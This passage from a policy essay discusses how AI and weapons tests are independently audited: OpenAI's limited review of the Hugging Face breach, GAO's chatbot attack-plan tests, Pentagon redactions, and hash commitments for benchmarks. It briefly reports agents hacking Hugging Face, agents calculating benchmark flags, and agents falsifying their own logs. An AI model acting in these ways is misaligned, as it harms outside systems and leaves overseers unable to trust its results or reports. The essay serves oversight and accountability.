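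OpenAI's limits on the review's scope mattered more than its redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not see its report before publication.

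On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in air crash investigations. The criticism is fair about the scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had called for investigations that also trace the cause of such behaviour in training, which METR said could take weeks or months. The review is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

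The organisations under scrutiny controlled the redactions when the Pentagon's weapons-testing office published its report in January 2022. The office released a public edition and a fuller one, marked as controlled unclassified information, for Congress and defence staff. The public edition lacked performance data on more than 20 weapon programmes, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The armed services, whose weapons the office tests, had the final say over what to restrict. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) quotes the office's acting head conceding that the arrangement satisfied the law but not really its spirit.

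The restricted edition soon leaked. Inside Defense reports that it put the F-35 fleet's average availability at 61%, below the Pentagon's goal. *Coalition to Pentagon*, a letter from campaign groups published by the R Street Institute, distinguishes information that an adversary could exploit from information that is merely inconvenient. The availability rate is arguably both, since it would help an adversary estimate how many aircraft can fly. The armed services should therefore not decide alone what to withhold. A year later, after consulting Congress, the office returned to a single public report. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes the office's director on the change.

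Even a reviewer with full access needs enough staff to use it. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon has since cut the testing office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and its programmes from 251 to 152, so there are now about five programmes per post, up from about two. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some staff now cover kinds of warfare in which they have no expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

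In a 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapon systems, GAO described what tends to go wrong without naming the weapons. In one case, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red (WRAL). The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) describes another programme that took months to install patches due within three weeks. An auditor could report on a secret range in the same way, writing that "a network fault let agents bypass the outer defences" without identifying the range.

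In October 2026 GAO reported on its own tests, which were of chatbots rather than cyber ranges. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan physical attacks, but its results identify the chatbots only as platforms A to D. GAO also withheld the prompts and the techniques for getting past safeguards (MeriTalk (2026)). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO asked outside experts whether the plans would work. GAO disclosed mistakes in the chatbots' answers, such as inaccurate maps.

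Withholding the prompts is easy to defend, because they amount to a solution path. Safety is a weaker reason to hide which platform did what, since all four eventually helped. But GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare them, so naming them would have encouraged a misleading ranking.

The companies needed more detail than the public did. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked GAO for anything that would help it reproduce the results. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model generally refused more. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody outside OpenAI verified this. Because OpenAI used a different model, its replay can't show whether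 GAO's original finding was correct.

| Case | Who inspected or tested | What the public received | Main gap for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | METR and Redwood staff | Detailed findings, 30 quoted passages | OpenAI set the scope |
| Weapon cybersecurity, 2018 | GAO | General findings | No way to connect a fault to a weapon |
| Chatbots and attack plans, 2026 | GAO and outside experts | Results by anonymous platform | No prompts, so no rerun |
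| Pentagon weapons tests, 2022 | The Pentagon's testing office | A report without some performance data | The armed services decided what to restrict |

A better agreement would let the tester remove details but not alter the conclusion, and would send disputes to a third party. The reviewers also need the right to publish that they could not reach a conclusion. The Pentagon office, DOT&E, did this when it reported that there were insufficient data to evaluate how a set of US Cyber Command systems would hold up under cyberattack. Congress can learn from this finding that the systems are unproven without attackers learning anything they could use.

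### Research centres as assessors of the US benchmark

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed outside assessors for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. It objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch errors. It wanted the Defense Department to give this role to federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government. It suggested MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

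The argument for the centres' independence is that their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is labelled "covered". This is a good argument for their independence from developers. The centres would also have less reason than METR to worry about whether an AI company will invite them back.

The centres are less independent of the government. All four already work under Defense Department contracts, and the department sponsors several of them. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre that found the benchmark badly designed would have to criticise part of the department that pays it. METR's experience shows that dependence can influence a reviewer's choices even when everyone acts in good faith.

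An executive order issued on 20 November, six weeks after the proposal, strengthens this objection. Contractors must now notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and must obey instructions to withhold information protected by executive privilege (Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House*). Those that don't comply risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman's *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (2026). If the order covers the research centres, which is unclear, the White House could try to stop an assessor from telling Congress about a flaw in the benchmark.

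The Federation of American Scientists accepts that assessors would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It is probably right about the expense, since three reviewers examined the Hugging Face breach in six days on site, with computing worth about $400,000. Time is a tighter constraint, because the government has a model for at most 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The centres could avoid this deadline by auditing each version of the benchmark before the NSA uses it.

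The proposal takes its division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the checking and government agencies make the decision. But FedRAMP's assessors work from a published standard. If the centres only measured models against the NSA's secret benchmark, they would reproduce any mistake in it, so the centres should also have authority to examine the scenarios, the scoring rule and the transcripts.

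A different sponsor might help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department that would evaluate AI models, among other tasks. The centre would be outside the Pentagon, but it does not exist yet, and the NSA would still control access to the benchmark. It may be best for a congressional committee or GAO to commission one of the existing centres and receive its report directly. That would not guarantee publication, as the Pentagon showed when it blocked GAO's audit of the F-35.

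### Proving that nobody changed the test

Auditors usually arrive after the test is over, by which time the tester could have changed the scoring rule to suit the results. A cryptographic commitment prevents the tester from doing this unnoticed. It relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a different one. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or make a second file with the same hash.

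Ostrey Power's laboratory could have used a commitment as follows:

1. Before the first run, it writes the scenario, the scoring rule and the planned number of runs into a file.
2. It adds a long random string to the file and keeps the whole file secret.
3. It calculates the hash and publishes it, with the date, somewhere that it can't later edit.
4. It runs the test and reports the score.
5. It gives the file to an auditor, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.
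6. When the reasons for secrecy have lapsed, it publishes the file so that anyone can repeat the comparison.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If a file contained only the sentence "A model passes if it completes at least 3 of 10 runs", an outsider who knew the format could calculate the hash for every threshold from 0 to 10 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file creates far too many possibilities to try.

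The laboratory should commit separately to each part that it may release at a different time. It plans to publish the controller code in December 2029 and the network layout in 2031. If it had put both into one file, nobody could check the code in 2029 without also seeing the layout. It should also number its commitments and announce them all. Otherwise it could commit to five scoring rules and later reveal only the most flattering one.

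A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the laboratory published the hash. It doesn't prove that the laboratory built the network described in the file, so the auditor still has to compare the file with the machines and the transcripts. It also doesn't prove that the test was sound. If OpenAI had committed to its ExploitGym set-up in advance, the hash would have matched even though agents could calculate the flags.

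The laboratory can also hash each transcript as soon as the run ends, which would reveal any later edits. Hashing would not catch an agent that falsified its own log during the run, as some of the Hugging Face agents did.

### Retired ranges and allied institutes

Publishing a retired range lets everyone inspect what only the auditors could inspect before. By then the models tested on it may be obsolete, but outsiders can still learn how careful the tester was. If AISI released The Last Ones with its transcripts and the public found no serious faults, readers would have reason to trust AISI's scores on ranges that are still secret.

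Outsiders might not be able to rerun the original test, because the model may no longer be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and even Wijk and colleagues could not query it. The transcripts would then be the only evidence of what the model did, so the tester should preserve them.

A tester also has to make sure that a retired range doesn't reveal the answers to its successor. The ExploitGym agents worked out how to calculate flags partly from the benchmark's published paper, and the benchmark still used its default setting. A new range therefore needs new passwords, new flags and a new way of generating them.

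Someone other than the tester should hold a copy of whatever the tester releases, because the tester can later delete it. After the Pentagon withdrew its testing reports in 2026, POGO could still find the files on the department's website on 17 August, but only because the Pentagon had removed the links and left the files in place.

Allied institutes could check one another's ranges before the ranges are retired. AISI could lend a range to CAISI, and both could run the same open-weight model on it with the same settings. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, one institute's setup probably had an undocumented setting or a fault. Neither institute would need a developer's permission, and the range would stay out of public view. The cooperation announced so far does not include such checks. After the July incidents, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes,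 independent evaluators and other developers to discuss how to run dangerous tests safely.
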